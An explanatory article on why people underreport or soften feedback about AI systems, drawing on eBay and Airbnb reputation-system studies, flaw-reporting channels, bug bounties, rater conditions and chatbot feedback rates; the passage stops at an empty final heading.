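# Collecting honest feedback about AI systems when people fear reprisal or leave reporting to others

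## What makes honest feedback hard to collect, and who is asked to judge AI systems?

A reputation system collects, combines and publishes feedback about how participants have behaved, so that strangers can decide whom to trust. An early example is the Feedback Forum of the auction site eBay. After a sale, buyer and seller could rate each other 1, 0 or −1 and add a short comment, and eBay showed each person's running total next to their screen name. In *Reputation Systems*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000) named three problems in eliciting such feedback: people may not bother to give it, negative feedback is especially hard to get, and honest reports are difficult to ensure.

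Developers, the companies that build AI models and control access to them, also rely on people's judgements. Users press a thumbs-down button, researchers write up faults, and paid raters score thousands of answers. The three problems may arise here too. Unlike an eBay seller, an AI model usually has no means or motive to punish a critic, but its developer can close the critic's account, withdraw access or sue.

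### The three problems

Resnick and colleagues began by explaining why people need feedback from strangers. A shopkeeper in a small town treats customers decently partly because they may come back and because they talk to their neighbours. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this the "shadow of the future". Two strangers who trade once over the internet don't expect to deal with each other again, so the seller is tempted to take the money and ship a scratched record. Published feedback gives the seller a reason to be honest because later buyers will read it, but this depends on buyers taking the trouble to write it. Without feedback, buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad refuse to pay full price, and good sellers leave until only the worst remain. The economist George Akerlof described this process as the "market for lemons".

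Published feedback is a public good because one person's use of it leaves just as much for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Public goods invite free-riding, which here means benefiting from other people's reports without writing any. Similarly, every driver on a busy street wants a pothole mended but assumes that somebody else has reported it. If a report takes five minutes to write and saves a hundred later readers one minute each, the group gains ninety-five minutes but the writer loses five. Resnick and colleagues noted that many eBay users left feedback anyway, and attributed this to community spirit, gratitude or a wish for revenge. They also considered paying people, but a flat payment rewards careless reports as much as careful ones. They suggested basing payment on agreement with later evaluations, the idea behind what economists now call peer prediction.

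People who give negative reports may also face retaliation, which is harm that someone does to them because of the report. A tenant with a broken boiler may keep quiet because she will soon need a reference from the landlord. Let *v* be what the reporter personally gains from reporting, *c* the effort, *r* the harm from retaliation and *p* the chance that it comes. A person who weighs only these things reports when *v* is greater than *c* + *p* × *r*. Praise seldom provokes anyone, so for praise *p* × *r* is close to zero. Fear of retaliation therefore removes complaints but not compliments, which produces selection bias, an error that arises because those who report differ from those who stay silent. The loss of reports because people expect punishment is called a chilling effect. Hiding the reporter's name lowers *p*, and a binding promise not to punish lowers *r*.

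Resnick and colleagues report that dissatisfied eBay buyers usually tried to negotiate first and left a negative rating only if that failed. Even then, they might hold back for fear of a negative rating in return or to avoid more unpleasantness. As a result, only very bad conduct showed up in the ratings. Sellers who were regularly a little slow or careless could keep a clean score, and later buyers had no way to avoid them.

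Getting more people to write reports does not solve the remaining problem of dishonesty. Many reports are unverifiable, meaning that only the reporter can check whether they are true. For example, a hotel guest might threaten to post that the receptionist was rude unless he gets a free night. The claim would be hard to refute because there may have been no witness. Resnick and colleagues mentioned this kind of blackmail and also its opposite, a ring of sellers who rate one another highly to inflate their scores.

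They concluded that reputation systems "shouldn't work in theory", yet seemed to work reasonably well. They had only modest evidence that the systems worked. Most eBay sales went through without trouble, and eBay itself credited the Feedback Forum for this. Researchers could test the claim properly only later, with marketplace records and experiments.

### How people report on AI systems today

The simplest channel is the pair of thumbs buttons under a chatbot's answer, which can send the developer much more than the user's rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows for storing the whole conversation for up to five years. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback from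 a user who has switched off activity saving includes the last 24 hours of chats, along with any uploaded files, and trained staff review them.

Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it and, for business accounts, from the customer's ID as well, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the account. These steps hide the user's name from the people who study the complaint, but the complaint is not anonymous when the user sends it, and the contents of a conversation can identify its author. The developer can use the complaint to improve its product, and later users benefit if it does, but they see no running total of feedback beside the model's name as an eBay buyer would beside a seller's. The feedback buttons are more like the customer surveys of ordinary businesses, which, as Resnick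 and colleagues remarked, tend not to publicise the complaints they collect.

Public voting is closer to the eBay model. On the website Arena, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the rankings. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that gives each AI model a strength. The predicted chance that one model beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so a model of strength 3 should win three quarters of its contests against a model of strength 1. Arena estimates the strengths from all the votes and publishes the ranking, which anyone choosing a model can read for free.

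Some of this voting serves developers privately. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* describes how a developer can test an unreleased model under a codename. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws the model first, then gives the developer the results and conversations and takes the model down. If the developer never releases that version, its score never appears on the leaderboard. If a model is already public, Arena does not let testing stop once it has begun, and it publishes the score. Arena removes personal details from conversations before sharing them, so the developer should not learn who voted against its model. Arena earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI companies and other customers.

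A vote or a thumbs-down shows displeasure without explaining it. In a flaw report, a user or outside researcher gives the developer or a shared body a structured account of a fault. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system, so a flaw need not have harmed anyone yet. They compared 12 channels for such reports, run by developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents, with forms ranging from 7 to 53 fields. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports: those run by Anthropic, the CERT Coordination Center (which handles software vulnerabilities) and the AI Incident Database. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that some of these channels existed.

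Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same fault. A researcher who wants every affected company to know must fill in each company's form. Users of the other models benefit only if the researcher does this extra work, so the free-riding problem grows with the number of developers. The system they built in response has six required fields and can send one report to many recipients.

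Some developers pay for reports through bug bounties. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems alongside its older one for security holes. The older bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Under the new bounty's rules, a researcher who reports that planted text can hijack an AI agent must show that the attack works at least half the time, so OpenAI can check the claim by repeating the attack. It can't check a complaint that an answer was cold or unhelpful in the same way. The new bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, although OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns for some of them. OpenAI's own staff decide which reports qualify. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI's bounty form did not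 allow anonymity.

Developers also invite outside organisations to test models, often before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers them money or free use of its models, though some decline, and payment does not depend on the results. Before testers publish, OpenAI reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy and must approve it. OpenAI knows who wrote each finding, and the public often does too, because OpenAI summarises such tests in the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI gets a second opinion and some credibility from the arrangement, but the public sees only the findings that are published.

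METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR restricts knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename, and tells staff not to base comments about AI companies on non-public information.

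Paid rating is the channel the public sees least. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to judge ChatGPT's replies to real users. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible replies. Contractors do not see the user's name, but they have less privacy themselves. The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) reports that a worker at Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Her managers never told her whose model she was working on and spoke only of "the client". Like most of the workers in the article, she asked for a pseudonym because she feared reprisals.

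Developers gain the most from accurate ratings, but there are often several firms between them and the raters, who are paid by the hour. An estimate in The Nation (2025) put the number of AI workers serving Google at up to 12,000, spread over seven to ten contractors. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. They found a median wage of $15 an hour and called for workers to be free to organise without fear of breaching restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Both organisations campaign on these workers' behalf and the sample is small, so the figures may not represent the trade as a whole.

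Lastly, developers' own employees test models. OpenAI describes extensive internal testing across capabilities and risks. These testers report to their employer, which knows their names and decides what outsiders will learn. Staff at an operator (a person or organisation that runs a developer's model for its own purposes) are in a similar position when the operator asks them to try an AI tool at work. Their feedback shows the company whether the tool works well, but an employee who points out its failures may be criticising a manager's purchase.

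### Who can hit back

On eBay in 2000, buyers rated sellers, who profited from good ratings and could respond to a bad one by rating the buyer badly. With AI, the party being judged, the party that profits from a good rating and the party that can retaliate are usually different.

| Setting | What the reporter rates | Who profits from a good rating | Who can punish the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
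| Sale on eBay, 2000 | The seller | The seller | The seller, with a bad rating in return |
| Public chatbot | An AI model | The developer | The developer, by suspending the account or suing |
| Commissioned test | An AI model | The developer | The developer, by withdrawing access or ending the contract |
| Paid rating | An AI model | The developer | The contractor, by ending the work |
| AI tool at work | An AI model | The developer and the employer | The employer, through discipline |

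An eBay buyer who hesitated to leave a negative rating only had to consider the reaction of the seller, whom they had just dealt with. Someone who criticises a chatbot has to guess how a company will react when it took no visible part in the conversation, and a Mercor rater may not even know which company that is.

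## What did eBay and Airbnb find out about silence and retaliation?

eBay's records eventually allowed economists to check whether sellers really punished critical buyers. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. eBay gave them the data in return for advice on improving its feedback system, and it changed the system in 2007. Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other, later tried hiding reviews from the other side and paying people to write them.

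### The order and timing of eBay ratings

About 70% of buyers and sellers left feedback, which is a lot for something that mainly benefits other people. Both sides left feedback in about 64% of sales, more than the 49% (0.7 × 0.7) expected if they had decided independently. Sellers in particular responded to buyers, leaving feedback 87% of the time once the buyer had done so and 51% otherwise. Many sellers wrote to buyers to ask for a rating or to promise one in exchange. This helped everyone by putting satisfactory sales on record.

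The two sides' ratings also tended to agree. Bolton and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares sales two at a time. It equals 1 if the sale with the better rating from the buyer always has the better rating from the seller too, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. Over all sales with two ratings, tau was 0.71. Sellers seem to have matched their ratings to what buyers had just said about them, because tau was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. If both people were only annoyed by the same problem, such as a parcel that arrived late and broken, tau should be much the same whoever rated first.

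The timing of eBay ratings supports the idea that sellers retaliated. Sellers rated second in more than 70% of sales where both ratings were positive, and in more than 85% where both were problematic (negative, neutral or later withdrawn). Sellers who left a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, but 2.98 days after a positive one. Buyers seem to have expected retaliation. When only the buyer left a problematic rating, the buyer had rated second in more than 70% of cases, after the seller had already left a positive rating and could no longer respond with a negative one.

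These patterns come from sales records, and sales in which the seller rated first may differ in other ways. For example, a seller might complain first because the buyer never paid. But sellers rarely had complaints of their own. The seller alone left a problematic rating in only 357 sales, compared with 3,239 for the buyer alone. The speed of the negative replies is also hard to explain without retaliation.

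Sellers had practical reasons to retaliate, apart from anger. Later buyers could see the retaliation in the seller's history and might hesitate to complain. eBay also deleted ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them, so a seller who retaliated could offer to withdraw their rating if the buyer did the same. Buyers had reason to care because about 65% of traders both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score. A person who complained about a broken lamp could get a bad rating in return and lose customers for their own goods.

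Both ratings were problematic in less than 1.2% of the sales that both sides rated. However, if fear of retaliation keeps buyers from complaining, sellers seldom need to retaliate. Two thirds of the 742,829 members with any feedback had a perfect record. The economists Dellarocas and Wood, cited by Bolton and colleagues, used the pattern of missing ratings to estimate that the buyer was at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of sales, although this depends on the assumptions in their model.

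### Two ways to stop sellers answering back

Bolton and colleagues considered two changes. One was blind feedback, where eBay would hold back each rating until both sides had rated or the deadline had passed. A seller could still leave a negative rating, but couldn't base it on the buyer's. But sellers would also lose their way of getting satisfied buyers to leave ratings. A dishonest seller could delay the publication of a buyer's negative rating by not rating the buyer, and go on cheating people until the deadline.

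The alternative was to keep the public ratings and add detailed seller ratings that only buyers could give. Sellers could not see which buyer had given which rating. A buyer who feared retaliation could then leave a positive public rating and an honest anonymous one. This risked confusing new members, who might not know which score to believe.

A few other websites already used blind feedback. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were problematic, compared with 1.4% on eBay's American site, and buyers left ratings almost as often. Brazilian deliveries may have been worse, though. RentACoder, where clients hired programmers, allows a fairer comparison because it switched from open to blind ratings in 2005. The average correlation between clients' and programmers' ratings of each other fell from 0.62 to 0.21. But the average rating did not change significantly, and programmers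 received fewer ratings than before.

Bolton and colleagues compared the two proposals under equal conditions in a laboratory market in Cologne with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, a seller offered a good to three buyers. Each buyer privately learned what the good was worth to them, a value *v* between 100 and 300 units of experimental money. The highest bidder won and paid a price *p*, roughly the second-highest bid. The seller then chose a quality *q* between 0 and 1. The seller earned *p* − 100*q* and the buyer earned *qv* − *p*. Suppose a buyer who values the good at 200 pays 150. If the seller delivers full quality, each earns 50. If the seller delivers nothing, the seller earns 150 and the buyer loses 150.

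After a sale, the buyer and seller could each pay 1 unit to rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. With open feedback, either could wait to see the other's rating before giving their own. With blind feedback, both had to decide at the same time. The third version kept open feedback and also let the buyer give a private five-point rating. Because the buyer's payment was automatic, a seller never had an honest reason to give a negative rating. Participants switched between buying and selling, so a bad rating could still hurt a buyer later.

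| Result | Open feedback | Blind feedback | Detailed seller ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain in efficiency over open feedback | – | 16% (not significant) | 27% |

High quality means at least 90%. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved, which was 47% with open feedback. With either change, buyers who rated were about 8 percentage points more likely to leave a neutral or negative rating than under open feedback, after allowing for quality and price. Most of the difference came from goods of 40% to 99% quality. Resnick and colleagues had suspected in 2000 that eBay's ratings didn't capture this kind of slightly careless selling.

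Each version had only eight independent groups of participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 16%, and it does not establish that detailed ratings work better than blind ones. The difference in the number of ratings is clearer. Sellers under blind feedback rated little more than half as often because they had nothing to respond to. The laboratory setting may also have exaggerated the benefits of both changes, because every participant sometimes sold and had a score to protect, while some real eBay buyers never sell anything.

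eBay chose the detailed ratings, tried them in several countries from March 2007 and introduced them worldwide in May. Buyers could give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, delivery speed and postage charges. Sellers saw only their averages, and only after at least ten ratings.

Some buyers used the new detailed ratings to complain in private. About 15% of buyers whose detailed ratings averaged 1, the worst possible, still left a positive open rating. Sellers gave these buyers a negative rating in return only 0.4% of the time, compared with 46.8% when equally unhappy buyers also left a negative open rating. The chance of retaliation, *p* in the previous section's formula, was therefore more than a hundred times lower for buyers who kept their criticism to the detailed ratings.

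The open ratings hardly changed. Most sellers still had a perfect open record, but very few had a perfect detailed average. Bolton and colleagues also report that after the change, sellers with good detailed scores became more likely to make a sale and those with poor scores became less likely. This would be the best evidence that the new ratings helped buyers, but eBay asked the researchers to keep the figures confidential, so nobody else can check it.

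In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. The economist Saeedi observed that the marketplace's overall quality improved once sellers could no longer retaliate this way.

### Airbnb hides reviews until both sides have written

Airbnb tested blind feedback on real customers in May and June 2014. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) analysed the experiment in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*. In the control group, each review appeared as soon as its author submitted it. In the treatment group, Airbnb hid each review until both guest and host had submitted one or the review period had ended.

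*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that hosts in the treatment group wrote 10% more reviews and guests 2% more. Guests wrote reviews with negative text 12% more often, and hosts 17% more often. In absolute terms, the change in guests' reviews was small. Among guests who left a review, the share giving five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share writing something negative rose from 13% to 14%.

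Guests also left 31% fewer one-star ratings, even though overall ratings fell slightly. This makes sense if some guests had been using one-star ratings to get back at hosts who had criticised them. Hiding the reviews removed both the opportunity to retaliate and the reason to be too kind.

The increase in reviews is more surprising, since blind feedback had reduced the number of ratings in Cologne. Fradkin and colleagues attribute the increase to curiosity about the other side's review, or a wish to make the reviews visible to other users. On Airbnb, a guest who wanted to read the host's review straight away had to write one first, whereas rating someone in the Cologne experiment did not unlock anything. Once their guest had submitted a review, Airbnb hosts in the treatment group were 74% more likely than those in the control group to write their own within a day.

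Airbnb adopted hidden reviews across its site in July 2014, and ratings shifted in the same direction as in the experiment. But Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection, the problem of bad sellers driving out good ones. Guests in the treatment group booked about 1% fewer nights by the end of the year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings changed so little that any benefit to later guests would have been hard to detect.

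Airbnb may also have had less to fix than eBay. *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews*, a preliminary draft by Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues (2015), used answers that Airbnb collected anonymously from reviewers and never published. About 97% of guests who reviewed said they would recommend the place. The draft concluded that fear and favour influenced reviews but had a fairly small effect overall.

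### Silence without retaliation

Many dissatisfied people stay silent even when nobody can retaliate. The economists Nosko and Tadelis studied eBay under rules that prevented direct retaliation. *The Value of Bad Ratings* (Keser and Späth, 2020) summarises their finding that the share of buyers who complained was much higher than the share of negative ratings. One likely reason is that a complaint can get the buyer a refund, while a rating mostly helps strangers.

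Nosko and Tadelis suggested treating silence as information. Their "effective percent positive" divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including those that nobody rated. A seller with 100 sales, 60 positive ratings and no negative ones scores 100% by the usual measure but 60% by theirs. They found that factoring this measure into eBay's search results matched buyers with better sellers. The method works without written complaints, but it requires a count of everyone who could have left a rating and some reason to think that the silent ones were less happy.

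When Airbnb asked guests why they had not left a review, some said that the host had been welcoming and they did not want to spoil the host's reputation. In the 2015 draft, 6% of the guests who said anonymously that they would not recommend a place still gave it five stars in public. Such mismatches continued after Airbnb hid reviews. They were more common when guests rented a room in someone's home than when they rented the whole place, perhaps because they had got to know the host.

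Keser and Späth's own experiment suggests that missing criticism does harm even when nobody can retaliate. In each of 20 rounds, one player could send up to 10 units of money to another. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the receiver decided how much to return. The sender could then rate the receiver, who could not rate back. In one version senders could leave positive or negative ratings, and in another only positive ones. They sent significantly less money in the second version. A third version, with only negative ratings, did about as well as the first. The experiment is an extreme case, since real websites lose only some of their negative ratings.

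### Paying for reviews

If people don't review because it takes effort, a platform can pay them. From April 2014 to May 2016, Airbnb offered some guests a $25 coupon for a review. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) studied the effects on about 655,000 listings. Each listing had been booked but had no reviews, and its guest had left more than a week earlier without writing one. Guests at half of the listings received an ordinary reminder, and the others received a reminder with the coupon offer. Fradkin and Holtz had both worked for Airbnb during part of the research and had held its stock.

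The coupon raised the share of guests who reviewed from 24% to 37%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. Guests who reviewed in the coupon group had not been harsher on earlier trips, so those who reviewed only because of the coupon had probably enjoyed their stays a little less. The 63% who still wrote nothing were more likely to have complained to Airbnb than those who wrote. The coupon also appealed less to people on long and expensive trips. It reduced selection bias, but many of the worst stays still went unreviewed.

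Later guests did not benefit. In the next 120 days, listings in the coupon group received about 1% more bookings, but the stays were shorter, and neither total nights nor revenue changed detectably. Guests who stayed at these listings over the following year later spent 1.6% fewer nights on Airbnb than guests at the control listings, or about 1% fewer after adjusting for differences between the guests and trips. Fradkin and Holtz take this as a sign that the coupons led guests to places that suited them less well.

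Reviews could become harsher on average and yet less useful to later guests. Suppose 100 people review without pay. Eighty had an excellent stay and give five stars. Twenty had a mediocre one, and four of them give five stars while the rest give four. The average is 4.84, and 95% of the five-star ratings come from excellent stays. Suppose another 100 people review for a coupon. Sixty had an excellent stay and give five stars. Forty had a mediocre one, and half of them click on five stars to get it over with while the rest give four. The average falls to 4.80, but only 75% of the five-star ratings come from excellent stays, so a later guest who looks for five stars is more likely to be disappointed.

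Something similar seems to have happened on Airbnb. When a listing's first guest gave five stars, the next rating was about 0.02 stars lower in the coupon group than in the control group. The difference is tiny, and Fradkin and Holtz urge caution. They randomly assigned listings to the coupon group but did not randomize which listings received a review, so the reviewed listings in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

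One extra review may also have made little difference because most listings soon got others. The median listing in the coupon group got its first review only six days earlier than the median control listing. Airbnb did not show an average rating until a listing had three ratings, and then rounded it to the nearest half star. A coupon might therefore have more effect where feedback is scarce and readers see each report in full.

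In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Fradkin discusses both Airbnb experiments. Each change produced more reviews and more criticism, but when he and his co-authors followed later bookings on the site, they detected no benefit to the market from either one. Anyone who looked only at the reviews would have judged both changes successful.

### When only one side rates

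Blind feedback protects critics from retaliatory ratings because the other side must submit a rating before reading theirs. AI developers don't rate users who give a chatbot a thumbs-down, but they can suspend a user's account after reading a complaint. Hiding the complaint until the developer has "reviewed" the user would not prevent this. Users would also not be curious to read the developer's review, so blind feedback would probably not produce the increase in reviews that Airbnb saw.

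Amazon's German marketplace is a closer comparison. Other sellers there could not see the ratings that buyers received, so sellers rarely rated buyers and had little power to threaten or reward them. From a survey of 91 sellers, Bolton and colleagues estimated that buyers left feedback in about 41% of sales, against about 70% on eBay. The ratings also varied more than eBay's open ones. The two sites differ in many other ways, but these results fit the evidence that reciprocity encourages people to leave feedback as well as distorting it. People who rate AI models may be freer to criticise than eBay's buyers were, but also less likely to leave any feedback.

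eBay's detailed ratings are the most relevant of these designs for people who fear a developer, but they relied on eBay standing between the two sides. eBay knew who had written each rating and gave the seller only an average. With a feedback button, the company whose product the user is criticising also runs the button and receives each complaint. A similar arrangement for AI would need someone other than the developer to collect the reports.

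An eBay buyer who openly criticised a seller had a high chance of retaliation, but the harm was usually one bad rating. A researcher who fears a lawsuit or the loss of access may face a much smaller chance of much greater harm. The eBay and Airbnb studies did not measure how people behave in that situation.

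## Why do most users never report an AI system's failures?

Most people who dislike a chatbot's answer have little reason to fear its developer, so the expected harm from retaliation (*p* × *r*) is close to zero. Users who stay silent must therefore see too little gain (*v*) or too much effort (*c*), unless they don't know that they can report.

A user reports a failure when *q* × *g* + *s* is greater than *c*. Here *q* is the chance that one report changes the system, *g* is what the change would be worth to the user, *s* is the satisfaction of helping, and *c* is the burden of reporting, including time, effort and loss of privacy.

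Suppose a chatbot keeps getting a tax rule wrong. A correction would be worth $20 to the user, and one report has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it, so the report's expected value to the user, *q* × *g*, is 0.02 cents. If the user values time at $15 an hour, the ten seconds needed to report cost about 4 cents, roughly 200 times as much. But if a million other people would also gain $20 each from the correction, the same report is worth an expected $200 to them. Since the user gains almost nothing personally, they will report the error only if helping others feels worth at least 4 cents.

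The loss of privacy can be a bigger drawback to reporting a failure than the time it takes. As described earlier, a rating can let the developer keep or train on the whole conversation. That may not bother someone who asked about a recipe, but someone who got bad advice about a miscarriage or a debt has more to lose. Developers may therefore receive the fewest reports about some of the most important conversations.

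Users have much more reason to correct the chatbot inside the conversation than to report the failure. A user who types "I meant this year's rules" may get a better answer within seconds, so *q* is high and the user gets the whole benefit. People correct the chatbot far more often than they press the button.

### How often people press the button

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's programmers use at work. They examined nine weeks of records from a random sample of 372 regular users, covering about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns. The users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to people's reluctance to interrupt their work. These figures come from one company's internal tool, and users of public chatbots may behave differently.

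People often rate AI systems when someone asks them to, as many eBay sellers asked their buyers to rate them. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 participants gave feedback on an AI agent after each completed analysis. They sent 96 reports over 111 conversations, and even the least active participant sent six reports over nine conversations. Ordinary users haven't agreed to give feedback, and nobody notices if they skip the rating.

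### Reasons for reporting and for staying silent

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. They looked for people who had already sent feedback, so the 84% who had done so is a poor guide to users in general, and the reasons people gave are more useful.

In a survey conducted six months after ChatGPT's launch, 78 people who had never sent feedback explained why. Twenty-seven had not known about the option, and seven were unsure how to use it. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, while 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one person was dissatisfied but expected feedback to make no difference. Many of these users never considered whether feedback was worth the effort. Awareness of the option may have risen since the survey.

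The survey's list of reasons did not include privacy or fear of OpenAI. Only the five people who chose "other" could have meant one of these, so the survey can't show how much such worries matter.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked 152 people why they had written comments. They gave each motive one point per person who selected it, with extra weight if it was that person's main motive. Contributing to AI development came first with 159 points, ahead of comments on a particular use (94), technical faults (74) and suggestions for features (73). Social or ethical concerns got only 32. This fits the idea that people report largely for the satisfaction of helping, although someone who reports a fault may also hope to benefit from the repair.

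These people had little evidence that their comments achieved anything. Only 17 of the 152 had heard back from OpenAI. About 29% agreed that the company had addressed their reason for writing, 24% disagreed, and the rest had no view. Users who never learn what happened to one report have little reason to send another.

People who give feedback also differ from other users. Daily users were more likely to press the thumbs buttons, and people with previous experience with AI tools were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, but they suggest that a developer who reads only the written comments will hear too much from enthusiasts.

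### Four barriers to useful feedback

Some users want to help but cannot say what went wrong, and others do not know that they can give feedback. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, were less experienced and mostly asked simpler questions. Several of them had not realised that they could give feedback, and one remarked that ChatGPT had never asked for any.

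Sharma and colleagues identified four barriers, each involving a failure by the chatbot and a response by the user. In the first, which they called common ground, the chatbot's answers drift away from the task during a long conversation, and corrections don't bring them back. Ten of the 16 participants described this loss of context. People then start a new chat, switch to another product or do the work themselves, without reporting the failure.

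One barrier to reporting is that checking an answer takes work. One person estimated that a chatbot invented one or two of every five research papers it cited. Others admitted that when short of time, they relied on a "gut check" or copied the answer without reading it closely.

The communication barrier arises when chatbots don't ask what an unclear request means and users can't put the problem into words. One participant struggled to describe where the parts of an image should go. Informativeness concerns the amount of detail. When the chatbot leaves out half of what the user wanted or changes things that were already right, the user replies with something like "try again", which doesn't identify the mistake.

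To test whether a better interface would help, Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat program that let users attach comments to particular sentences, undo changes and compare two answers side by side. A separate panel showed questions to help users turn a vague complaint into an instruction. Twenty volunteers completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each.

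| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 78% | 85% (difference could be chance) |
| Average length of feedback | 242 characters | 585 characters |
| Users' rating of their own productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

The feedback improved, but writing it took more effort, and nine of the 20 participants still felt that the burden of getting it right fell on them. They rated the finished text from the two systems almost the same. The test also doesn't show whether more people would give feedback, because the participants had agreed to spend the time and could not finish the tasks without correcting the chatbot. An interface like this might get better reports from people who already want to report, but it could raise *c* for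 everyone else.

### Is feedback rare or common?

Sharma and colleagues start by noting that feedback is scarce, citing a count of 38,992 conversations with feedback out of 1.02 million, or 3.8%. But in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found feedback in more than half of users' messages at later points in a conversation. Both figures draw on *WildChat*, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering free access to people who agreed to have their chats recorded.

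The 3.8% is a share of all conversations, and in most WildChat conversations the user sends only one message, so never reacts to an answer in writing. Liu and colleagues counted messages instead of conversations, and left out the first message of each conversation because it comes before any answer. All 34 WildChat conversations they labelled by hand had at least two user messages.

They also defined feedback broadly, to include praise, outright complaints and any message that rephrased the request, corrected the answer or asked for something missing. If a user gets a chart and then writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", that counts as negative feedback, though many people would consider it the next step of the job.

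*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Sharma and colleagues credit for their count, used narrower categories of feedback and had GPT-4 do the labelling. It found feedback in 12.8% of 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one user message. This figure is probably too low even by the paper's own definition, because GPT-4 caught only 48% of the dissatisfied messages that human readers identified in 50 conversations. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used the broad definition and a different automatic method, and found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one user message.

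| Who counted | What counted as feedback | Counted out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | All turns | 0.6% |
| Nam and colleagues | Positive or negative tone | All turns | About 8% |
| Count cited by Sharma and colleagues | Feedback written in the chat | All conversations | 3.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | Signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction | Conversations with several user messages | 12.8% |
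| *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* | Also rephrasing and requests for more | Conversations with several user messages | 48.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, WildChat | The same broad definition | Users' second messages | 88% (30 of 34) |
| Liu and colleagues, WildChat | The same broad definition | Users' fifth and later messages | 99% (85 of 86) |

The last two rows come from a tiny sample, and most of the later messages come from long conversations. Satisfied users have less reason to continue, so those still writing at the fifth message are often people who haven't yet got what they wanted. Liu and colleagues also labelled conversations from LMSYS, a collection from the voting site now called Arena. Earlier researchers had selected these conversations because they contained feedback, so they can't be used to estimate how common feedback is.

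WildChat doesn't represent all users either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites evidence that heavy users dominate it more than they do a random sample of Microsoft Copilot users. The figures are still compatible, because people seldom deliberately send feedback to the developer, but those who keep talking to a chatbot often reveal that its last answer fell short.

### What implicit feedback can replace

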